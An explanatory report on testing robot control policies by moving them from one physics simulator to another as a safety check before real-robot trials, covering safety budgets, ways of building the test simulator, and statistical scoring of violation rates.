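# Testing Robot Policies Between Simulators as a Proxy for Safety on Real Robots

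## What is a sim-to-sim test, and why run one before or instead of a robot trial?

A sim-to-sim test checks a robot controller without using a robot. Engineers train the controller in one physics simulator, then run it without further training in a second simulator that behaves differently. If the controller relies on a quirk of the first simulator, the test may reveal it. The test matters most for safety, because a controller that respects a limit during training can exceed it when the physics changes. On a physical robot, exceeding that limit can break the robot's leg or injure a bystander.

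### The policy and the simulator

Researchers call the controller a *policy*. It is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in what the robot senses and outputs what it does next. The example here is the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot roughly the size of a dog. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a method for moving policies safely from simulation to hardware. The robot has to follow commands to walk forward, step sideways or turn. Many times a second, the policy reads the joint angles, the motion of the body and the current command, and sends every motor a new instruction. Because these instructions are real numbers, such as a torque or a target angle, the problem is called *continuous control*.

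The policy learns by reinforcement learning, a repeated process of trial and error. The robot acts, its state changes, and it receives a reward, a number that is higher when it follows the command better. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

Early in training, a robot mostly falls over, which is one reason to train it in a simulator. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) observe that a learner has to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them, and in simulation those visits do no harm. They also cite speed. As and colleagues report that one of their training algorithms completes 200 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. A physical robot taking fifty steps a second would need to run nonstop for 46 days to complete as many.

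The simulator achieves this speed by approximating. Its physics engine, the software that computes motion, contact and friction, usually treats the robot's links as perfectly rigid, reduces a foot on the ground to a few contact points and lets the motors deliver torque the instant a command arrives. Few simulators model the battery, although a drop in voltage lowers the torque the joints can produce. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) catalogue many more simplifications in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. They call the difference between the simulated and real environments the *reality gap*, and distinguish it from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a particular policy does in the two. A policy that tolerates the physical differences can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. Conversely, a policy that scores very well in simulation by exploiting an error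 in the physics may fail on the robot.

### Safety as a budget

Testing whether a policy is safe requires a numerical measure of unsafe behaviour. On the Go1, excessive joint motion can make the legs strike one another, even before any joint reaches its mechanical stop, which can cause falls or serious damage. As and colleagues therefore score each control step 1 if any joint is in the outermost 25 per cent of its range, and 0 otherwise. They chose joint angles partly because the real robot measures them accurately, so the score has the same meaning in simulation and on hardware.

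The standard formal problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the dynamics (the rule, possibly random, by which a state and an action lead to the next state), a reward r and a cost c. For a policy π, the two totals of interest are

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ],

where t counts the control steps, E denotes the average over many runs, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The task is then to

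maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

with d as the budget. In words: among all policies whose average accumulated cost stays within the budget, find the one that walks best.

A policy that meets this constraint may still push its joints too far now and then. The budget limits an average, so nine walks with few violations can offset a tenth with many, and any d above zero allows some steps in the outer quarter of the range. This is a weaker guarantee than "the joints never leave their limits", and "safe" in this literature usually has the weaker meaning.

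Both totals depend on the dynamics as well as the policy, so the same trained network has a different expected cost in each simulator and on the robot. The value of sim-to-sim testing depends on how much we can infer about the expected cost on the robot from the expected costs in the two simulators.

An engineer could instead fold the joint limit into the reward as a penalty, but would then have to guess how heavily to weight it against walking speed. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a paper on legged robots that walk and handle objects, says explicit constraints make controllers easier to interpret and tune because the limits stay in physical units. The approach can also handle several limits at once, as Kim, Oh and colleagues show in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), where each limit has its own cost function and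 threshold. However, the lunar paper notes that the usual methods need an extra learned estimate for every constraint, and that training becomes less stable as the number of constraints grows.

### Training across many simulators

No engineer knows the exact friction, motor strength and mass distribution of a given Go1. One remedy is system identification, which means measuring these quantities and correcting the simulator to match, but the measurements go out of date. Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020) point out in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a single robot's parameters can vary considerably with temperature, humidity and wear.

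*Domain randomization* handles uncertain quantities by drawing their values at random during training. The policy practises in many slightly different simulated worlds, in the hope that the real robot will resemble them closely enough. Some versions randomize what the robot sees, such as lighting and textures, but the dynamics matter more for joint limits. Zhao and colleagues describe a five-fingered robot hand whose designers randomized the size of the objects, the masses of the links, surface friction and the damping of the joints, among other things.

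If ξ stands for one such draw of the parameters, the CMDP becomes

maximise E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ] subject to E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d.

The cost is now also averaged over simulators. Suppose the budget is 10 and training uses ten simulated Go1s. A policy with a cost of 5 on nine of them and 45 on the last averages 9, so it passes. If the real robot is like the last one, the policy's cost on it is more than four times the budget.

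*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) represents the deployment environment as ξ*, a fixed but unknown value of the same parameter, and identifies the mismatch between ξ* and the training distribution as a potential safety hazard. This notation implies that some setting of the simulator's parameters would reproduce the real robot. As and colleagues instead give the real dynamics a separate symbol, p*, and leave open whether any ξ produces them. That is closer to the situation with a real Go1, which may have slightly flexible legs and an ageing battery that the simulator's parameters may not capture.

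Transfer is *zero-shot* when a policy goes from simulation to the robot without further learning or adjustment there. This is the harder case for safety because the policy must stay within its budget from the first step. Domain randomization alone does not ensure this, since As and colleagues found policies that met the constraint in simulation but broke it on hardware.

### How the test works

Aljalbout and colleagues give a general recipe for sim-to-real transfer in which evaluation on the target robot comes straight after training. A sim-to-sim test adds a stop between the two:

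1. Train the policy in simulator A, which may be a single simulator or a whole randomized family, until its cost there is within the budget d.
2. Freeze the policy, so that nothing in it changes from this point on.
3. Run it in simulator B, which training never used, under the same definition of cost and the same kind of commands.
4. Average the accumulated cost over the runs and compare it with d.

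Simulator B may be a different physics engine, the same engine with a heavier robot, or a more detailed model of the same machine. If the Go1's budget is again 10 and a policy accumulates a cost of 6 in A and 14 in B, the policy has met its joint constraint under the physics it trained on but violated it under physics that were new to it.

The condition that training never used B rules out fine-tuning in B, which some methods do deliberately, using a high-fidelity simulator as the last stage of training before the robot. It also rules out adjusting the training settings until the result in B looks good. Tangri and Calliess raise this problem about their own comparison, in which SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in every test environment, but with a safety setting tuned separately for each one. Tuning that way on a robot would require first running some policies that may be unsafe.

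The comparison with d in the last step also needs justifying, because the literature often scores transfer differently. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) defines a policy's gap as its score in the simulator minus its score in the real world, on the same metric, and rates one training method above another if its gap is reliably smaller. This is a sensible measure of predictability, but it reveals little about safety. If the budget is 10, a policy with a cost of 40 in both places has a gap of zero but incurs four times the allowed cost. A policy whose cost falls from 9 in training to 3 in the test has a larger gap but stays within the budget.

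### Why not go straight to the robot?

The simplest reason to run a sim-to-sim test is that a robot trial can break the robot. The behaviour of a policy under test is still uncertain, and the failure being tested for on the Go1, driving the legs too far, damages the machine.

Robot trials are also few and slow. As and colleagues ran ten trials per policy on the Go1 and five on a remote-controlled car, and someone had to attend each one. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, by contrast, several methods could each use up to 10 million steps in the test environment per training run, with 20 runs using different random seeds. At fifty steps a second, 10 million steps would take a quadruped about 55 hours of continuous walking. No laboratory would repeat that twenty times to produce one line of a chart. How many trials a safety claim needs is a separate and serious question.

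Experimenters also can't repeat a robot trial exactly. In their Go1 trials, As and colleagues gave every policy the same sequences of commands, which is about as much as an experimenter can hold fixed. The battery drains, the motors warm up, and the robot's feet never land in quite the same places. If one policy does better than another, some of the difference may come from these changes. In a simulator, two policies can start from the same state and meet the same disturbances.

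The last advantage, and probably the largest for research, is that a simulator lets researchers check a method's safety judgments against the right answer. Tangri and Calliess obtain the true cost of each policy by averaging many runs in the test environment, to whatever precision their computing time allows. They can then see whether a method that declared a policy safe was correct. The simulator also provides exact quantities, such as the number of collisions, that a physical robot may have no sensor for. Researchers can also find out how well the best possible policy would do. As and colleagues report performance in their simulated tests relative to the optimum in the test environment, which is unknown for a physical Go1. This comparison shows how much walking ability a method gave up for caution.

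All of these answers are true of simulator B, but it is less realistic than a robot trial. Da and colleagues compare three evaluation settings on this tradeoff. The middle one replaces the full real-world task with a reduced physical version, such as a closed track for a self-driving car or a room with motion-capture cameras for a robot.

| Setting | Where the policy runs | Cost of testing | Safety of testing | Realism |
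|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-real | The real system in its real surroundings | Highest | Lowest | Highest |
| Sim-to-scaled-down-real | A controlled physical test site | Intermediate | Intermediate | Moderate |
| Sim-to-sim | A second simulator | Lowest | Highest | Lowest |

In this table, "safety" means the safety of running the test. Sim-to-sim testing is appealing because it is perfectly safe even with a dangerous policy, but it does not make the policy any safer. The ranking is qualitative and does not show how much realism a particular second simulator loses. Da and colleagues describe sim-to-sim evaluation as a preliminary step, often from a cruder simulator to a more faithful one. In many published tests, however, the second simulator is different from the first but no closer to any real robot.

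### Comparing algorithms and screening a policy

Whether that is a defect depends on what the test is for. Researchers use sim-to-sim tests to compare training algorithms. As and colleagues trained policies on six simulated tasks with their own method and several rivals, using five random seeds each, to see which methods kept their policies within the cost budget once the dynamics changed. Such a test evaluates the method, and each policy is only a sample of what the method produces. The second simulator has to differ from the first in a known and relevant way, but it does not have to resemble a real machine. Tangri and Calliess's experiments include HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional, two-legged runner that incurs a cost whenever it runs faster than 3.21 metres per second. Because HalfCheetah has no physical counterpart, the sim-to-sim test replaces a robot trial altogether.

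An engineer with a Go1 on the bench has to decide whether to load one policy, from one training run, onto that robot. The second simulator stands in for that particular machine, so its value depends on whether it models the machine correctly where the first simulator did not. Knowing that the training method did well on average over five seeds and six tasks is little help. Tangri and Calliess make a similar point about the mathematical guarantees that some safe-training methods carry, which apply to the training procedure and don't establish whether an individual policy is safe in the environment where it will run. In screening, a failure is more useful than a pass. It does no physical harm and gives the engineer a reason to keep the policy off the robot, at least until somebody has explained the failure. A pass allows the engineer to proceed to a careful physical trial, but the policy's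 safety on the real robot is still unmeasured.

The two uses are easy to confuse because some papers call their second simulator "real". Tangri and Calliess write of "sim-to-real benchmarks" and a "production environment", but all three of their production environments are software, and one is a four-by-four frozen-lake grid with no robot. As and colleagues define the symbol M* as the real environment and later use it for the simulated test environment as well, although they report their hardware trials separately. In their charts of those trials, "sim-to-sim" labels scores measured in simulation during training, whereas this report uses the term for a test in a second simulator. The quickest way to tell what a paper did is to check its experimental section for the make of the robot, the number of physical trials and the sensor that recorded the cost.

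## How is the difference between the two simulators made?

Experimenters have four main ways to make simulator B differ from simulator A, the training simulator. The mildest changes a few numbers in A's settings, and the most drastic replaces A with a separately written program. Each imitates a different mistake engineers can make about a robot, and each leaves part of A in place. If a policy relies on a flaw in that part, the test will not reveal it.

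| Construction | What the experimenter changes | Real-world error it imitates | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted range | The values of parameters that training already varied | The robot's mass or friction is further from the estimate than the engineer expected | The list of uncertain parameters, the equations, the solver |
| Held-out parameter | A quantity that training kept fixed | The engineer overlooked a quantity, such as the weight of a payload | The equations and the solver |
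| Richer equations | The equations of motion, for example by adding a lag in the motors | The robot has a physical effect that the training simulator omits | Usually the engine and the robot's geometry |
| Separate engine | The software that computes motion, and often the models of the robot and its surroundings | The training simulator approximates contact or motion badly | The task, the cost, and every simplification that both programs share |

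Richer equations and a separate engine create a *structural mismatch*, a difference that no setting of A's parameters can reproduce. Shifting a parameter's range or holding a parameter out creates a difference that A can reproduce, but only with settings the policy never trained on.

### Changing the numbers

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses both of the milder constructions on the same five tasks. The tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite (RWRL), which is entirely simulated despite its name. In one task, the policy swings up a pole attached to a sliding cart. In the other four, a two-legged walker or a quadruped has to walk or run. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and a step counts as a violation if the cart slides too far, a walker's joint moves too fast or a quadruped's joint bends too far. A policy is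 allowed up to 100 violations per run, or a tenth of the steps.

They first train a policy for a million steps in a single environment where every parameter has its nominal value, and repeat this with five seeds. They then freeze the policies, vary one parameter across a range and run each policy ten times at each value. For comparison, they also train policies with two versions of domain randomization. One randomizes the parameter that the test will vary, over half the width of the test range, and the other randomizes a different parameter.

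| Robot | Parameter varied in the test | Nominal value | Test range | Training range, same parameter | Training range, different parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.875 to 1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Contact friction, 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Quadruped | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 750 to 1,250 | Contact friction, 1.00 to 2.00 |

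Both versions face the same test. For a policy trained on poles of different lengths, the test is a shifted range that is half familiar, but for a policy trained on poles of different masses, length is a held-out parameter. Whether a parameter is held out therefore depends on how the policy was trained, so the same test can be much harder for one method than for another.

Across all tasks and test settings, policies from ordinary safe training stayed within the budget 51 per cent of the time. Randomizing the tested parameter during training raised this to 76 per cent, but randomizing the other parameter raised it only to 55 per cent. An experimenter who tests only the parameters randomized in training will therefore see a rate of roughly 76 per cent, while the rate on a real robot that differs in a way nobody thought to randomize would probably be closer to 55 per cent.

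Their own method, RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), reached 80 per cent without being told which parameter would change. It collects data in the single training environment and then imagines that each movement had turned out somewhat differently. If the robot went from state s to state s′, RAMU considers alternatives of the form

s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

drawing x at random between −0.2 and 0.2 for each coordinate. If a joint turned by 0.10 radians, the alternatives range from 0.08 to 0.12. RAMU draws five of them, estimates the future cost after each, and gives the worst estimates the most weight. With the published settings, the worst of the five receives about 46 per cent of the weight and the best about 6 per cent, where a plain average would give each 20. Policies trained this way keep a margin against errors in the dynamics generally. A rival method, which trained against an adversary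 that occasionally replaced the policy's action with a harmful one, did about as well at 82 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on the test ranges. The pole length varies by 25 per cent either side of its nominal value, the quadruped's density by 50 per cent and the walker's torso by 67 per cent. Narrower ranges would almost certainly have raised every method's score. Queeney and Benosman also chose how strict to make each safety constraint. Of four levels, they chose the strictest at which ordinary safe training could still earn as much reward as a policy with no constraint, or the level that came closest if none did. This is a reasonable way to avoid a test that is too easy or too hard, but it means the figure of 51 per cent safe depends on the design of the test as well as the training method.

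### Changing the equations

A longer pole obeys the same equations as a shorter one. Real robots also differ from simulators in ways that need another equation. Suppose that simulator A makes the usual simplification of instant torque, so that τ = u, where u is the command and τ the torque at the joint. In simulator B, the torque approaches the command gradually:

dτ/dt = (u − τ)/T.

No fixed mass, friction or motor strength in A reproduces the lag in B, because the torque in B depends on earlier commands as well as the current one. With a time constant T of 30 milliseconds, a motor in B that starts from zero delivers 49 per cent of a new command after 20 milliseconds and 74 per cent after 40, so a motor in A weakened to match the torque at 20 milliseconds would be wrong at 40. A policy that learned in A to brake a leg just before its limit will brake too late in B, and randomizing the leg's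 mass during training may not help.

How the difference is made can also change which method looks best. In a comparison by As and colleagues, SPiDR and RAMU performed similarly on RWRL tasks, but only SPiDR stayed within the budget on a simulated race car whose test simulator includes phenomena that the training simulator lacks. A plausible explanation is that RAMU's imagined variations, which stretch or shrink a movement the training simulator has already produced, poorly imitate an effect that never occurs there, though the comparison doesn't test this.

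A researcher can make any of these changes by copying a simulator, altering the copy and treating it as the real world. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the "simulator" and "real" environments as having the same states, actions, rewards and starting point but different dynamics. The paper also assumes that no parameter setting makes the two match, so domain randomization is unlikely to succeed.

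Wagenmaker and colleagues' remedy differs from the zero-shot transfer that most safety tests examine. They train a varied set of policies to explore in the simulator, reasoning that a robot can gather useful experience with much less precise movements than it needs to complete a task. Those policies then collect data in the real environment, where a new policy learns from it. The researchers tested the approach on manipulation tasks between simulators, then on a physical Franka arm that had to push a puck. On the arm, it succeeded in all six trials, while a policy transferred directly from simulation succeeded in none.

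The altered copy gives an experimenter a lot of control because everything except the alteration is identical. A change in the policy's cost must come from the alteration or from chance, and enough runs can rule out chance. But both simulators share any error the experimenter leaves unaltered. If the original simulator treats the robot's legs as perfectly rigid, so does the copy, and a policy that would shake a flexible leg can pass the test.

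### Replacing the engine

Running the policy in a different physics engine removes some of those shared errors. Two engines can load a robot with the same masses, link lengths and friction coefficients and still move it differently. A computer cannot quickly calculate an exact solution to the equations of a walking robot, so each engine's developers choose their own approximations.

**Contact.** Some engines treat surfaces as hard, so that a foot stops when it reaches the floor. Others treat them as slightly soft and push the foot back harder the deeper it sinks. Each foot of a standing 12-kilogram quadruped carries about 29 newtons if the weight is spread equally. Each foot then sinks about 3 millimetres into a simulated floor with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and about 0.3 millimetres into a floor ten times stiffer. The softer floor spreads a landing over more time, which lowers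 the peak force and changes how far the knee bends. The forces are harder to calculate when several feet touch the ground at once, because the force at one foot affects the forces at the others. An engine usually estimates these forces and corrects the estimate repeatedly, and it may stop after a fixed number of rounds with some error remaining.

**Friction.** Under the usual textbook rule, a foot holds as long as the force along the ground, in any direction, is no greater than μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the foot down. To simplify the calculation, an engine may instead apply this limit separately to the forward and sideways components of the force. A diagonal push can then reach √2 × μN, or 41 per cent more, before the foot slips. A policy that learned in such an engine to turn by pushing off diagonally could slip in one that follows the textbook rule,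 even if both engines use the same μ.

**Time step and integration.** An engine advances the robot in small jumps and needs a rule for computing each new position and velocity. Consider a weight on a spring with no damping, which should swing forever. Many engines for rigid robots use a semi-implicit rule, which computes the new velocity from the current force and then the new position from the new velocity. As long as the step is short, the swing keeps roughly its original size. A fully implicit rule, common in cloth simulation, uses the force at the end of the step. It remains stable with very stiff materials but removes energy. Over a time t with steps of length h, the swing shrinks by a factor of

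(1 + ω²h²)^(−t/2h),

where ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second. For a frequency of 20 and steps of 5 milliseconds, only 37 per cent of the swing remains after one second. With steps of 1 millisecond, 82 per cent remains. The lost energy is an artefact of the calculation, but to a policy it is indistinguishable from real damping, and the policy can learn to depend on it.

**Motors and delay.** A policy often outputs a target angle, which a lower-level controller converts into torque. One simulator may compute this torque once and hold it for the whole step, while another recalculates it as the joint moves. The simulators may also have different delays between the sensor reading and the response. A joint turning at 10 radians per second travels 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in 20 milliseconds. If the cost counts every control step that a joint spends near its limit, as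 on the Go1, a 20-millisecond delay can raise the cost even when the robot walks normally.

Small differences also grow. A foot that slips a centimetre changes the robot's posture, which changes the next command and the next foothold. After a few seconds, a robot running the same policy may be in quite different positions in the two engines. Comparing the engines on a single run therefore makes little sense.

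*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, to develop control programs for a two-armed robot. The agent practises in one simulator, and a second, independently written simulator stands in for the real robot. For moving plates and scanning barcodes, the agent practises in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and its programs are tested in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. For folding towels, the pair is FLASH and MJWarp Flex, which can both simulate deformable objects. The simulators in each pair differ in their physics code, contact solvers, object models, image rendering and system parameters. The agent can't inspect the test simulator's code or internal state.

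SimEX is not a sim-to-sim test in this report's strict sense. The agent doesn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, the score measures task success but not safety, and the agent gets five trials in the test simulator to repair its programs before the final evaluation. One comparison method is closer, because it optimizes its programs in the first simulator and runs them in the second without repair. It succeeded in 27 per cent of plate trials, 36 per cent of towel trials and only 2 of 175 barcode trials. SimEX, with five repair trials, reached 94, 67 and 85 per cent on the same three tasks.

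The unrepaired programs' failures can't be attributed to physics alone. The programs find objects from camera images, so a change in rendering could make them fail before the gripper touches anything. Changing everything at once imitates the variety of errors on a real robot, but it makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. To find out whether contact was responsible, an experimenter would have to keep the robot model, images and delays the same and change only the physics engine, or change one engine setting at a time.

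Simulators with separate engines can still share errors. Even if different teams wrote them, both may assume rigid links and a fully charged battery, and both may load the same wrong mass from the manufacturer's data sheet. If a policy behaves identically in both, the engineer learns nothing about these shared errors.

### How large should the difference be?

The experimenter chooses the size of the difference as well as its kind. If the simulators are identical, every policy that met its budget in training should pass, and if they differ enough, no useful policy can. The test separates good methods from bad ones only at some sizes in between.

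Theory offers a way to measure the size. Wagenmaker and colleagues start from the same state and action in both environments and compare the probabilities of what happens next. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any event. If this distance is never more than ε, and a run lasts H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, a standard result known as the simulation lemma guarantees that

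J_real(π_sim) ≥ J_real(π*) − 2H²ε,

where π_sim is the best policy in the simulator and π* the best in the real environment. The possible loss grows with the square of the run's length because an early error can affect every later step. The total reward can't exceed H, so the guarantee is empty once ε reaches 1/(2H). For a run of 1,000 steps, that is 0.0005.

By the same reasoning, the total safety cost of one fixed policy can change by no more than H²ε if each step costs at most 1. On an RWRL task with 1,000 steps and a budget of 100, guaranteeing a change of no more than 10 requires an ε of at most 0.00001. Few simulators could meet this standard. Total variation distance is also a poor measure when the physics has no randomness. If two deterministic simulators always place a joint a thousandth of a degree apart, they never produce the same next state, so the distance is 1, its maximum.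 As and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the outcomes are and is therefore small in this case.

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) prove a different kind of guarantee and then test it under changed dynamics. They first train a policy, the *guide*, to move around a simulated course without hitting obstacles. A second policy, the *student*, then learns to reach a goal under unfamiliar dynamics. As soon as the student incurs a safety cost, the guide takes control for the rest of the run.

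Their theorem gives conditions under which a safe guide remains safe in new environments. It assumes that the new environments have the same actions as the training environment and at least as large a cost budget, that their dynamics differ from one another by a limited amount, and that the guide still receives all the information relevant to safety. Under these assumptions, there is some distance δ such that any guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the training dynamics is also safe in every new environment. The proof takes δ to be the distance from the training dynamics to the furthest of the new ones, so every new environment lies within the region where the guide is already safe.

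The proof is sound, but its premise is hard to satisfy. The engineer doesn't know δ for a real robot, and there may be no useful policy that is safe over the whole region. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that does nothing is often safe everywhere. They try to make the guide safe over a wider region by disturbing its actions during training, but a link between the amount of disturbance and δ has been proven only in special cases, so they have to measure the result.

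For the measurement, the robot's mass and friction each take eight values from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values, which gives 64 combinations. The robot is a small vehicle that can drive and steer. The first course has one fixed hazard, the second has five hazards that change position, and the third has eight hazards and eight movable vases. The costs below are for guides trained without disturbance and guides trained with random noise at a weight of 0.29.

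| Course | Cost limit | No noise: average cost | No noise: worst cost | With noise: average cost | With noise: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 316.7 | 805.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 268.6 | 862.6 | 18.1 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards, eight vases | 25 | 89.3 | 536.9 | 168.2 | 859.0 |

Most guides learned to drive safely under the original dynamics. On the first and easiest course, the guide trained with noise stayed within the limit in all 64 combinations of mass and friction, while the guide trained without it failed badly. On the two harder courses, every guide broke the limit in its worst case, whatever kind or amount of disturbance it had trained with. The experiment used only one batch of guides, so Zubia and colleagues warn against ranking the noise levels from it. The higher costs with noise on the third course could be chance.

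The full test with a student used one of the hardest combinations, a robot with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. With a guide trained under noise on the five-hazard course, the student's training had almost no excess cost from the start. Other guides that coped well with changed dynamics on their own were poor at rescuing a student, perhaps because taking over from a policy that is already in trouble requires different skills. Even in this severe test, the theorem's assumptions hold by design, because the experiment keeps mass and friction within a chosen range and the only new information in the target task is the position of the goal, which the guide can ignore. On a physical robot, an engineer would have to justify those assumptions.

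Researchers can guard against choosing a convenient gap by widening it gradually and reporting the safety cost at every size, as Queeney and Benosman do in their detailed charts. Readers can then see where each method first exceeds its safety budget and compare that point with what is known about the robot. For example, if the robot's payload can vary by only 20 per cent, a failure at 60 per cent matters little.

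Researchers who use a separate engine can't set the size of the gap this way, and it may be larger than the gap between a simulator and a real robot. When Hu and colleagues moved SimEX to a physical robot, again with five trials for repairs, it folded a towel in half in 8 of 10 attempts. In the test simulator, it had succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts on one half-folding task and 8 of 25 on another. Those tasks started with the towel shifted or rotated, which may account for some of the difference, but in this case the test simulator seems to have been harder than the real robot.

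## How is safety scored in a sim-to-sim test?

A test in simulator B, the test simulator, produces a cost for every control step of every *episode*, which is one run of the robot from its starting position until the task ends or time runs out. Researchers summarize these costs in one or two scores. The choice of score matters because a policy can pass on one and fail badly on another.

| Score | What it measures | What it hides |
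|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average total cost per episode, compared with the budget | A few terrible episodes among many harmless ones |
| Episode violation rate | Share of episodes with at least one violation | How long or severe each violation was |
| Step violation rate | Share of control steps in violation | Whether the violations came in one episode or many |
| Share of seeds over the limit | Share of training runs whose policy exceeds the budget | How far over the budget those policies went |
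| Worst episode | Highest cost in any episode | How often such an episode happens |

### The average and the tail

Most papers on constrained training report the expected cost, but they don't all add it up the same way. Queeney and Benosman sum the costs over 1,000 steps, so a violation counts the same whenever it happens. As and colleagues define the budget on a discounted total, so later steps count for less.

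Discounting suits the learning algorithms but is an odd way to measure safety. Suppose a walking robot spends 100 consecutive steps beyond a joint limit, at a cost of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps add 63 to the total if they start at the beginning of the episode, but only 0.4 if they start at step 500. The strain on the leg is the same in both cases, and at 50 steps a second, step 500 comes only ten seconds into the walk.

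The discounted total also runs on forever in theory, while a test has to stop. Tangri and Calliess therefore add an allowance for the steps nobody observed,

γᴴ c_max / (1 − γ),

where H is the number of steps tested and c_max is the highest possible cost of one step. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the allowance is 13.4 after 200 steps and less than 0.01 after 1,000. If the budget is 10, no policy can pass on 200-step episodes, however well it behaves.

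An average cost, discounted or not, can hide rare disasters. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 95 per cent of episodes and 400 in the other 5 per cent. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 400 = 20, which is within a budget of 25. A second policy, with a cost of 30 in every episode, exceeds that budget. If 30 means a few brief excursions past a joint limit and 400 means a robot thrashing on the floor, most engineers would probably prefer the second policy.

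A short test of the policy with the rare disasters is also unreliable. Ten episodes have a 60 per cent chance of including no bad one, which gives a measured average of 0. A single bad episode raises the average to 40, and the policy fails. A ten-episode test can never produce the true average of 20. The worst cost observed also depends on the number of episodes. Ten episodes include a cost of 400 only 40 per cent of the time, while a hundred include one 99 per cent of the time, so a policy can look safer simply because the experimenter tested it less.

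A stricter requirement limits the probability of an expensive episode:

P(C > d) ≤ δ,

where C is now the cost of a single episode and δ is the acceptable risk. With a budget of 25 and a δ of 1 per cent, the policy with the rare disasters fails. As and colleagues tried a training method designed for this kind of limit, SauteRL, which keeps a running count of the cost and penalizes the reward once the count passes the budget. Combined with ordinary domain randomization, it still produced policies that broke the constraint on a simulated cart and pole when the dynamics changed. Training for a stricter limit evidently doesn't remove the need to test under different physics.

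These scores also depend on how the cost treats severity. On the Go1, a joint barely inside the outer quarter of its range incurs the same cost as one pressed against its stop. For their race car, As and colleagues instead multiply the cost of hitting an obstacle by the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed of a crash quadruples its cost. Any hazard that the cost leaves out has no effect on the scores.

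Counting violations by the step can also make a policy that crashes look safer than a cautious one. *DexDICE* (2026) describes policies that learn from demonstrations to drive a robot to a goal, and measures the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to an obstacle. A collision ends the episode, so a policy that drives straight into a wall may record only a few unsafe steps, while one that squeezes slowly past an obstacle records many. *DexDICE* accounts for this by also reporting the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal without a collision.

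### How many episodes does a claim need?

Suppose a policy completes n independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well for large n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this formula and the results for 20 and 50 trials. The other rows come from the same calculation.

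| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even if a policy had committed no violations in all ten of As and colleagues' trials on the Go1, they couldn't have ruled out a violation rate of one in four. A simulator can easily run 10,000 episodes, and if none contains a violation, the upper bound on the rate falls to 0.03 per cent. But that bound applies only to simulator B, and running another million episodes would lower it without revealing any error in B's physics.

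A single violation in ten episodes weakens the claim considerably, because it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 39 per cent. This bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the method to certify reinforcement-learning policies because common approximations understate the uncertainty when the failure rate is close to 1 or, as in most safety claims, close to 0.

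The calculation requires independent episodes drawn from the same conditions. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, 10,000 episodes are just repeats of the first. The experimenter has to vary the starting states, commands or disturbances, and the bound covers only the variation they chose.

Showing that the average cost is within budget can also take more episodes than expected. In Queeney and Benosman's tasks, an episode's cost can reach 1,000 and the budget is 100. If a policy violates the limit at every step in 26 per cent of its episodes and never in the rest, its average cost is about 260, but a run of ten episodes would still be cost-free about 5 per cent of the time. Without further assumptions, it takes 29 cost-free episodes to show with 95 per cent confidence that the average is at most 100. If some episodes incur costs,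 a standard bound that assumes only that costs range from 0 to 1,000 needs about 15,000 episodes to come within 10 of the measured average. Tangri and Calliess use a bound that adapts to how much the costs vary, which can need far fewer episodes when they vary little.

Some researchers estimate the whole distribution of outcomes instead of one average, as *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) does for policies that imitate demonstrations. For safety, this would show how often the cost exceeds any chosen level. The guarantee is harder to obtain because it has to hold at every level at once. If 100 episodes all have a cost below 50, the standard inequality for whole distributions still allows up to 12 per cent of future episodes to exceed 50, while the formula above, which covers only that one level, allows up to 3 per cent. The paper develops tighter bounds than the standard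 ones, which it criticizes as needlessly loose.

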